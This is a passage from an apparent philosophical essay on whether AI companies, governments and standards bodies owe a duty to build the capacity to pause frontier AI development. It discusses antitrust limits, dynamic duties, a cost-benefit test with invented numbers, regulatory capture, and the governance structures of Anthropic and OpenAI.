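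Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In the same year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and tens of thousands of people signed it. No company paused, and Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow.

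### The limits that competition law sets

Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a major obstacle to their scheme. The main American provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, such as agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way.

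Safety may not be a good defence even if the court does weigh harms and benefits. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers cannot count on that.

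The legal risk grows as a pause becomes more likely to work. A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are riskier than pausing alone but easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective, and that a plaintiff could use the same features to prove that the companies had a deal. The monitor and penalty in the two-company game would be good evidence of one.

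Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, and Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that it also cites the employees' July statement. The lawsuit doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, but it gives executives a reason to avoid discussing a slowdown, which is the first step in fulfilling a duty to organise.

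The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Caution is warranted because leading companies might use a pause to keep newcomers out.

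An antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. Another thought a standards organisation might be able to address safety concerns under existing law. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies can work together on safety more than the argument about a waiver suggests, as he writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

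Competition law therefore changes what the companies would have to do, but they would still have to act. They can draft a scheme, ask the Justice Department to review it, and ask Congress to make it compulsory. Felstead notes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required companies to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Congress would have to pass that statute, so legislators also belong to the group that needs organising.

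### Whether everyone's duty is no one's

A problem for a shared duty is that if it belongs to everyone, perhaps nobody in particular has to act on it. Even if we know that the AI industry must make a slowdown possible, we don't yet know what Google DeepMind must do. Schulz, in *Und was ist meine Rolle?* ("And what is my role?"), examines how hard it can be to get from what people ought to do together to what each of them ought to do.

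In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas instead starts with what each member of a group would have to do if the group had an obligation, and uses this to work out which groups could have one. This is a useful test for broad claims about the industry. If nobody can say what each company would have to do, the claim that the companies share a duty is probably empty.

A duty to organise passes this test more easily, because each company has its own duty and an outsider can tell when it has failed. A company that ignores an invitation to talks, or never says which terms it would accept, has not done its part. The duty doesn't settle who should go first, but this is a minor problem, because if several companies circulate draft agreements at once, the worst result is that they have more to read.

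Each company may also want to wait for the others to act. In the game, a company that restrains itself alone gets the worst result, so waiting to restrain makes sense. But a company has much less reason to wait before making a conditional offer, such as a promise to admit inspectors on the day its rivals do, because it loses almost nothing if they refuse.

Companies can take some steps alone, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators before OpenAI followed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread this way partly because companies compete for staff. But hosting evaluators need not slow a company down, so the example is weak evidence that rivals would copy a slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the frontier needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just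 ad hoc decisions to slow down".

It is harder to criticise someone for waiting when nobody else seems willing to contribute. Hindriks argues in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* (2022) that if too few people are willing, someone may have a duty to increase their number, but only if the prospect of success is good enough and that person can improve it to an appropriate extent.

A company could abuse that condition by claiming that its rivals would never cooperate. It should therefore have to show that it has made them a serious offer, because a refusal is much better evidence than a guess about what they would say. If its rivals and the relevant governments had rejected every serious offer, and the company could do nothing to make cooperation more likely, then on Hindriks's account it would have no duty to try again until circumstances changed.

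## The view that no one is yet bound by such a duty

Companies, officials and groups of rivals might all be able to bear a duty to build the capacity for restraint, but none of them may have one yet. Some people think nobody can have duties that depend on tools that do not exist. Others think the need for those tools is so uncertain that money and skilled people would do more good elsewhere. Still others worry that the tools would be dangerous, because whoever controlled them could use them to protect a market position, spy on people or gather power. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

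### Ought implies can

Most philosophers accept some version of "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Under this principle, American and Chinese AI companies have no duty today to pause together and check on one another, because nobody has built the means to check.

One can argue further that building the capacity to restrain frontier AI makes sense only if somebody may later have a duty to use it. If rival states will never be able to restrain frontier AI together, that duty will never arise, and nobody has a reason to prepare for it.

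People inside AI companies sometimes reason in a similar way. Clark writes that slowing the technology would probably be good if it were possible, but that "in the absence of a coordinated, global slowdown" the world is left with its current situation. He co-wrote Anthropic's call for the option to pause, so he is not offering this as an excuse. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes this view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

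The argument is right that nobody has a duty to carry out an internationally verified pause this month, but people can still have a duty to make one possible. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert calls duties to expand what one is able to do "dynamic duties", an idea he developed mainly in his work on global poverty and human rights. A government with too few clinics cannot treat every sick person this year, so it has no duty to. But it can train nurses and build clinics, and Gilabert would say that it ought to. This duty is consistent with "ought implies can", because the government can take the first steps now.

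In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith also distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, such as weak institutions or hostile public opinion, only make it less likely, and people can change them over time. Most of the obstacles to restraining AI are soft, such as the lack of a treaty, the small number of inspectors, and executives' worries about competition law.

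Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, discusses obstacles that look harder in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks a large coalition of countries could control computing power well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building catastrophically dangerous AI. He doubts it could do so for decades, because algorithms would keep improving. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the first would take one year and the second two.

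The principle that "ought implies can" may well rule out a duty to make a thirty-year ban enforceable, since perhaps nobody can do that, but it doesn't rule out a duty to make a pause of a year or two possible.

Inability can also come from what people expect of one another. In an example from Carlsmith, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country gets there first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If you are sure the rival will rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 per cent to 50, and few gains would be worth that. If both countries say that restraint is impossible because the other will never agree, they make it impossible. Carlsmith admits that a government that doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever anyone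 else does.

### Why missing tools are a poor excuse

A critic could accept dynamic duties in general and still ask why anyone has this one. John Rawls offers a possible basis in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thinks everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions where they exist, and to help establish them where they do not, if they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". He calls the duty natural because it binds people regardless of their promises or jobs.

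Rawls had in mind institutions such as constitutions and courts, so extending his duty to an AI inspectorate requires an argument. A few companies are taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who have no say in it, which seems unjust. Institutions that let the public stop them would partly correct this. The condition that the duty not be too burdensome also seems sensible, because it would excuse a junior engineer or a small start-up long before it excused OpenAI or the US government. But the duty covers only just institutions, so nobody could use Rawls to defend an inspectorate that persecuted people.

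It also matters why an agent is unable to act. Suppose a lecturer has to supervise an exam in another city at two o'clock, and the only train leaves at nine. If she stays in bed and misses it, she cannot get there in time. Philosophers disagree about whether, at noon, she still ought to be there at two, or whether her only wrong was missing the train. Either way, her inability does not excuse her, because she could have avoided it and could have foreseen that it would matter. Governments would be in the same position if they needed a joint pause in 2028 and could not have one because nobody had paid for the monitoring equipment in 2026.

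Companies can also already slow down to some extent. In September, David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, asked why they needed the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Amodei has since confirmed that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks's question is a good reply to a company that says it can do nothing. But a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead, so his question does little to show that the means for a joint slowdown are unnecessary.

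### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

Even if restraint is possible, it may be a poor use of effort. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe an approach that would put much more of that effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, while clinical trials still take years.

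Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If that is right, a hospital will have to defend itself against criminals with powerful AI whether or not the leading companies slow down. Better security and tested backups would protect it from many kinds of attack, including some that don't involve AI, while a system for pausing AI development would not protect it if nobody ever used the system. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had argued earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species.

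This is a serious argument about priorities, but a weak argument against building any capacity for restraint. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and resilience takes time to build. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. People trying to close that gap would presumably welcome slower frontier development. Resilience also works best against harms that a society can survive and repair, so it is a poor substitute for restraint if the danger is a permanent loss of control.

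Resilience may not stay neglected either. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). A pledge doesn't guarantee working defences, but as resilience attracts more money, its neglect becomes a weaker reason to give it more.

### Whether anyone knows what to build

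In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) raises a more practical problem with pacing, which is that "no one knows what that means". He says governments could limit inputs such as compute, require developers to pass safety standards before continuing, or cap how much progress developers may make in a given time. He thinks most ways of pacing development are almost unworkable today. Input limits, for instance, look fairly easy to game.

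People who support pacing also want different things, and it is hard to blame a company for not building a capacity that nobody can describe. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, says in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Another supporter Mowshowitz quotes has "no idea" how to slow AI down or how to measure a speed limit.

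Leicht himself draws the opposite conclusion. He expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has worked out how. If they have no good method, he thinks they will use crude ones, such as banning the release of new models or shutting down a company or two. Even people who want fast progress therefore have a reason to prepare a better method.

Leicht's objection does defeat a duty to build any particular system today. But if nobody knows what to build, the first duty is to find out, which need not take much time or money. Lifland and colleagues spent "the better part of a week" on their proposals for pacing American companies, and called them less polished than their earlier work. A government could pay several competing teams to work on the problem for six months and then test their designs.

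### Putting numbers on the decision

Uncertainty about the need for restraint does not settle whether to prepare for it, since people insure against things they do not expect. A rough test is to build the capacity now if

p × q × H > c + m × M

p is the chance that restraint will be needed, q is how much building the capacity now adds to the chance that restraint will work, and H is the harm that successful restraint would avert. The terms that count against building are c, the cost; m, the chance that someone misuses the capacity; and M, the harm the misuse would do.

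Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 5 per cent, q is 10 per cent and H is $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.10 × $100 trillion, or $500 billion. Suppose also that the capacity costs $20 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of being misused in a way that does $20 trillion of harm. The expected cost is $20 billion plus $200 billion, or $220 billion, so on these numbers governments should build it.

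| What changes | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Build now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 billion | $220 billion | Yes |
| The same resources would do $200 billion of good if spent on resilience | $500 billion | $400 billion | Yes |
| The chance that restraint is needed is 1 per cent | $100 billion | $220 billion | No |
| The chance of misuse is 5 per cent | $500 billion | $1,020 billion | No |
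| The chance of need is 1 per cent, and safeguards cut the chance of misuse to 0.2 per cent | $100 billion | $60 billion | Yes |

In the second row, c is the value of the best other use of the resources, which is the right way to count the resilience alternative. With the other numbers unchanged, that use would have to be worth more than $300 billion, or fifteen times its cost, to change the result.

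The chance of misuse matters far more to whether the capacity is worth building. With no chance of misuse, it is worth building if the chance of needing it exceeds 0.2 per cent. That threshold rises to 2.2 per cent with a 1 per cent chance of misuse, and to 10.2 per cent with a 5 per cent chance. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore make more progress by making the capacity hard to abuse than by arguing about the danger.

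If governments could build the capacity to restrain frontier AI just as well in five years, building it now would add nothing. But Barnett thinks some losses of control over AI are almost impossible to reverse, and if so, waiting is risky.

H should be the harm averted minus the benefits that restraint would delay. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) that, for people alive now, even well-run restraint should last a few years at most. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population, and safe superintelligence might save many of them. Carlsmith adds a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.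 Carlsmith thinks the first years of a slowdown would easily achieve this, but that decades of it might not. These losses occur only if somebody uses the capacity for restraint, so they count much less against building it.

Anyone can use the test to justify almost any project by making H large enough, say by counting every future generation, or to forbid it by making M equally large. A favourable result also shows only that the capacity is worth building. It does not settle who has a duty to build it or how much they must give up to do so, which are questions of fairness.

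### Regulatory capture

Fears of misuse include regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its own interests. When Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November that included compulsory risk assessments and independent audits, Sacks called it obvious regulatory capture. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that such rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

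Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. An assessment costing $20 million, for example, would take 0.04 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, and all of it at a start-up with sales of $20 million. A limit on capabilities could protect the leaders even more, because it might keep them in front for as long as it lasted. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to keep what is effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

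A company's motives do not determine whether a rule is good. Seat-belt laws save lives even though seat-belt makers profit from them. But Sacks's point about costs would be a problem even if Amodei's motives were pure. Lawmakers could answer much of it by applying the rules only to very large training runs, which would exempt most custom models. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. The exemption would also shrink if regulators had to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Start-ups exempt in 2027 might not be in 2029, and governments might then have to pay for their assessments.

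Timothy Noah argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) that AI needs regulation but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems the right lesson to draw from the risk of capture. If governments do nothing, the leading companies will design the tests and choose the auditors. Fear of capture is therefore a reason for governments to build more of the capacity, with their own staff and money.

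### Surveillance and concentrated power

Carlsmith supports "building the brakes" so that people can restrain AI if they get stronger evidence that they need to. His main concern is that this could concentrate power, though he worries less about that within one country. An AI regulator could approve or stop training runs without controlling a powerful model of its own, just as the US aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any.

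These roles are harder to keep apart between rival states. Before an international body could approve the next stage of American AI development, its inspectors might have to see American companies' most valuable secrets, and the US would reasonably fear that some inspectors would pass those secrets to China. Governments might try to avoid this problem by merging frontier development into one shared project, or one country might use overwhelming military power to impose restraint on the rest. Either approach could put enormous power in very few hands, and Carlsmith remains uneasy about military dominance even when a democracy has it.

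Surveillance is another drawback. Inspectors can count chips in large data centres without learning much about anyone's private life, but they would need far more intrusive monitoring to be highly confident that nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms. Carlsmith calls such monitoring "extremely scary". He also worries that democracies could give up a lead to authoritarian states, and thinks some advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

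Restraint can do harm even if no one abuses it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would ideally want a worldwide pause but was unsure about a partial one. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. If a government banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could advance extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought a pause through executive orders, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it, would probably do more harm than good. Yet he thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that a pause "needs to be prepared for at all".

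An unrestrained AI race could also concentrate power in whichever company or government won it, so m should include only the misuse that the capacity adds, just as q includes only the success it adds. A slower race might even lower the total risk of tyranny by giving legislatures and courts time to adapt. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks the overall effect is unclear, and says that people who want restraint for safety shouldn't assume it will help with every other danger.

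Carlsmith suggests reducing the chance of abuse by dividing oversight among several independent bodies, adding sunset clauses so that powers expire, and requiring transparency. One agency could count chips but have no power to order a halt, while another could order a halt but have to publish its reasons. Both could lose their powers after two years unless the legislature renewed them. But divided agencies may act too slowly in an emergency, and a sunset clause could end a restriction when people need it most.

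The danger of abuse limits what anyone has a duty to build. Inspecting large data centres and giving a regulator the power to stop a training run seem acceptable with safeguards against abuse. Secretly monitoring every AI researcher's messages, or arming one state to enforce a worldwide ban, could easily be too open to abuse even if restraint turned out to be necessary. Nobody has a duty to build tools like that, and governments probably have a duty not to build them.

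## Whether AI companies, states and standards bodies can be moral agents

An organisation has no duty to build anything unless it can have duties at all. On List's account, it must be able to make moral judgements, have the information it needs, and control what it does. Whether OpenAI or the US government meets these conditions depends on who makes its decisions and how.

An organisation can also meet the conditions to different degrees. Suppose one company's directors hear about a dangerous model within an hour, and another's hear after a month. Both companies may be well enough informed to have duties, but the first is much better placed to fulfil them.

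### Who decides at Anthropic

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors bought about $94 billion worth, based on the number and price that Anthropic (2026) announced, but they got almost no control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the sale, explains that two small groups hold most of the power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

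Neither group makes everyday decisions in that role. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees influence the company mostly by choosing directors and giving advice. The board supervises the executives, who decide with their staff how to build and release models.

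In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had not seen any explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board.

According to French, a decision belongs to a company if someone made it under the company's own rules. Anthropic may well have clear rules for stopping a training run without listing them in a share prospectus. But an outsider who thinks Anthropic ought to be able to stop a run within an hour cannot tell from the prospectus whose order would count as the company's decision.

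According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders cannot agree, the founders' share has its votes divided in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. A proposal backed by 60 per cent of the ordinary votes would then pass with 60 per cent of all votes, even though the founders were split. Anthropic's decision can therefore differ from what any particular founder wants, which makes it easier to see the company as having views of its own. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone controls a majority of the votes, so Meta is closer to the kind of organisation that, for Pettit, merely expresses one person's mind.

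A single vacancy can remove the trust's majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust had four of the seven seats, but one of its four was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. He could therefore settle a vote that the trust's directors were supposed to be able to win.

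Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four members in late October fit that description: the head of a health charity, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist.

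### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company that the Foundation controls. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, although it owned only 26 per cent of the company when the structure took effect in October 2025. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold that stake.

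Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group has assessed the risks. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and, Stokel-Walker notes, halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. So OpenAI has a clearer public answer than Anthropic about whose decision counts, at least for releases.

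There is now some evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers, which critics doubted it would ever do. When OpenAI adopted the structure, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted one who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the company. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, reports court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had formally requested a delay to models twice without meeting resistance, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. The public does not know what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted.

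Another criticism is that the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the structure's first year, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who are not also on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that the Foundation's board members largely defer to Altman. This overlap makes it harder to see the Foundation as a separate agent that could judge the company unfavorably. It is no reason to doubt that OpenAI as a whole is an agent, and it may even make OpenAI more unified.

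The formal structure may also matter less than it seems. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was reinstated four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. OpenAI had made the decision under its own rules, but people with no vote on the board got it reversed.

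An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, so the episode is a poor guide to how OpenAI would treat a costly safety decision. Still, anyone relying on the board's power to halt a training run should ask whether the staff would comply.

OpenAI's main weakness as a moral agent is probably information, because its safety committee cannot exercise moral judgement about dangers that nobody reports to it. Not For Private Gain notes that the staff who responded to the Hugging Face incident had linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier problems. Its members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that it had its own staff.

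### Whether a company can act on reasons that cost it money

A company that responded only to profit would fail List's condition about moral judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to prevent this. Such corporations must pursue a stated public purpose as well as their shareholders' financial interests.

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security issues. On these issues, the California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) allows them to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

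Suppose the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether to spend $500 million on equipment that would let rivals check the company's data centres. Anthropic's directors may approve the spending if they think the benefit to others is worth the cost to shareholders. OpenAI's directors must ignore the cost to shareholders if the decision counts as one about "safety and security". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly defined that phrase. If the company treated the speed of development as an ordinary business matter, the requirement to ignore the cost to shareholders would not cover much of the capacity for restraint.

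Enforcement is also uneven. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for striking the wrong balance, and they are the people most likely to lose money from restraint. OpenAI also answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who made its restructuring conditional on these promises. Delaware's attorney general wanted the safety mission to come first and not be "diluted" by the company's financial interests, according to Delaware News (2025).

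Commercial pressure probably limits Anthropic more than the law does. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic is growing much too fast to need that long, but it could not give up most of its sales for several years. Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not pace its development alone, apart from hosting embedded evaluators.

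Financial pressure does not stop an AI company from being a moral agent, just as a large mortgage does not stop a person from being one, even if he cannot afford to resign on principle. Anthropic delayed pretraining a model by six weeks, and OpenAI's committee has held up releases, so both companies seem able to accept some delay for the sake of safety. Investors' demands and competition from rivals are a better excuse for refusing a long pause than for having no stopping procedure.

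Anthropic and OpenAI therefore qualify as moral agents, though imperfect ones. Anthropic could strengthen its position by publishing who may halt a training run and who hears the appeal if executives disagree. According to loops, Anthropic's trust must already receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic could extend that right to any model that crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI could give its safety committee full-time staff and require executives to report serious incidents to it within a day. An AI company would stop qualifying if its rules or its owner left nobody free to act for any reason except profit.

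### Why a state might qualify

The political theorist Toni Erskine set out a test for institutions in *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001). She thinks an institution can be a moral agent if it has

- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities, so that it does not depend on who they are;
- a structure for making decisions;
- an identity over time;
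- a conception of itself as a unit.

The United States meets all four criteria. Its population has changed completely since 1790, but it is the same state. Congress, the president and the courts make its decisions, and it repays money it borrowed under earlier presidents. Its officials also sign treaties in its name.

Erskine's criteria exclude nations, as distinct from states, because a nation has no way of making decisions. They also exclude "the West", so saying that the West ought to build a system of chip inspections does not assign that duty to any moral agent.

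Erskine also considers "quasi-states", which other countries recognise as states but which lack the institutions to govern effectively. A government with no engineers who can inspect a data centre has a mild version of this problem, but it can still have a duty to hire such engineers.

Most of these criteria help to show that a state is a single, lasting agent, but they do less to show that it can recognise moral reasons, which List also requires. However, legislatures regularly debate whether a policy is wrong as well as whether it will work, and courts sometimes strike down laws for violating people's rights. Functioning states therefore seem at least as capable of moral judgement as companies.

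### Doubts about states as agents

Some scholars think that treating states as persons takes a figure of speech too literally. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, argued in 2004 that states are persons, and Peter Lomas replied a year later that this was anthropomorphism. Lomas's worry resembles individualists' objections to treating companies as moral agents, and the replies are much the same.

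In *Not in Their Name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith asks whether a state is a collective agent and whether ordinary citizens belong to it. She concludes that ordinary citizens are not to blame for what their states do, but that people who work in public services may be. A voter in Ohio, for example, has no part in deciding whether to inspect data centres and might not know that anyone has proposed it. If Lawford-Smith is right, "the US has a duty" is mostly a claim about the US government and its staff. The state then includes fewer people but is easier to see as an agent, because officials have roles and procedures that citizens in general do not.

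Fleming (2017), in *Moral Agents and Legal Persons*, offers a way to avoid the dispute. He contrasts the theory that states are moral agents, much like human beings, with a "functional" theory from international law, in which a state is a legal person that acts through its officials and needs no mind of its own. A baby who inherits a house can owe tax on it, which her guardian has to pay for her. Similarly, a state could have a duty to the world to build an inspectorate, and whoever held office would have to carry it out.

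The functional theory explains legal duties well, such as those under a treaty. It is less clear that the theory can support a moral duty that no law or treaty has created, because the baby owes tax only under a tax law. Until governments agree on rules for restraining AI, a defender of the theory may have to say that the moral duty belongs to the officials. That would come close to individualism, though the duty would pass from one official to the next.

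### Elections and rival agencies

Building the capacity to restrain AI could take many years, and governments reverse their policies. The US left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. If the US did the same with an agreement on AI, other countries would have little reason to rely on its commitments.

Reversals like this make a state unreliable, but they don't show that it has stopped being an agent. A man who joins a gym, quits and joins again is still one person, and he still owes any fees he agreed to pay. Each American decision on the climate agreement also came from a president whom the country's rules allowed to make it.

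The government of 2026 cannot guarantee what the government of 2034 will do, so it cannot have a duty to guarantee it, but it can make some outcomes more likely. Suppose an inspectorate takes eight years to build, with two presidential elections in that time. If the winner of each election has a 30 per cent chance of cancelling the project, the project has a 49 per cent chance of surviving both. If Congress puts the project into law and funds it for several years at a time, the chance of cancellation might fall to 10 per cent per election, which would raise the chance of survival to 81 per cent. These numbers are invented, but on this reasoning a state with a long-term duty should begin by making the work hard to cancel.

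States have maintained safety oversight through changes of government before. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants under eight presidents from both parties. China holds no competitive national elections, so it lacks one common cause of policy reversals. But its policy depends more on the views of one leader, which raises the same doubt as Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

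Conflicts between government agencies are a different problem. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. These actions are consistent, since people often investigate firms they also buy from. The US would contradict itself if its diplomats promised Chinese inspectors access to American data centres while the defence department barred them. It could still act as one agent if the president, Congress or a court settled the matter and both departments obeyed. If nobody could settle it, the US would have no position on inspections, just as the board that voted inconsistently had no coherent position on its training run.

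Functioning states are therefore stronger candidates for a long-term duty than AI companies. They last longer, and they can make laws that bind people who disagree. They are worst at keeping promises that rest on one leader's policy. A statute, steady funding and a named official to settle disputes between agencies would make a state better able to fulfil the duty. Its status as an agent would be in doubt only if it could no longer settle such disputes at all, as can happen in a civil war.

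### How standards bodies reach agreement

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees, one of which, SC 42, covers AI. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on standards but is part of the government.

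| | SC 42 | JTC 21 | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experts whom national standards bodies send | Experts who join through European national standards bodies | Federal employees, with outside advice |
| Who votes | National bodies, with one vote each | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | Nobody; officials decide |
| Who pays | National bodies, buyers of standards and the experts' employers | Much the same, with some money from the European Commission | Mostly Congress |
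| Who can set it a task | Its parent bodies and their members | CEN and CENELEC, which may decline a request from the Commission | Congress and the administration |

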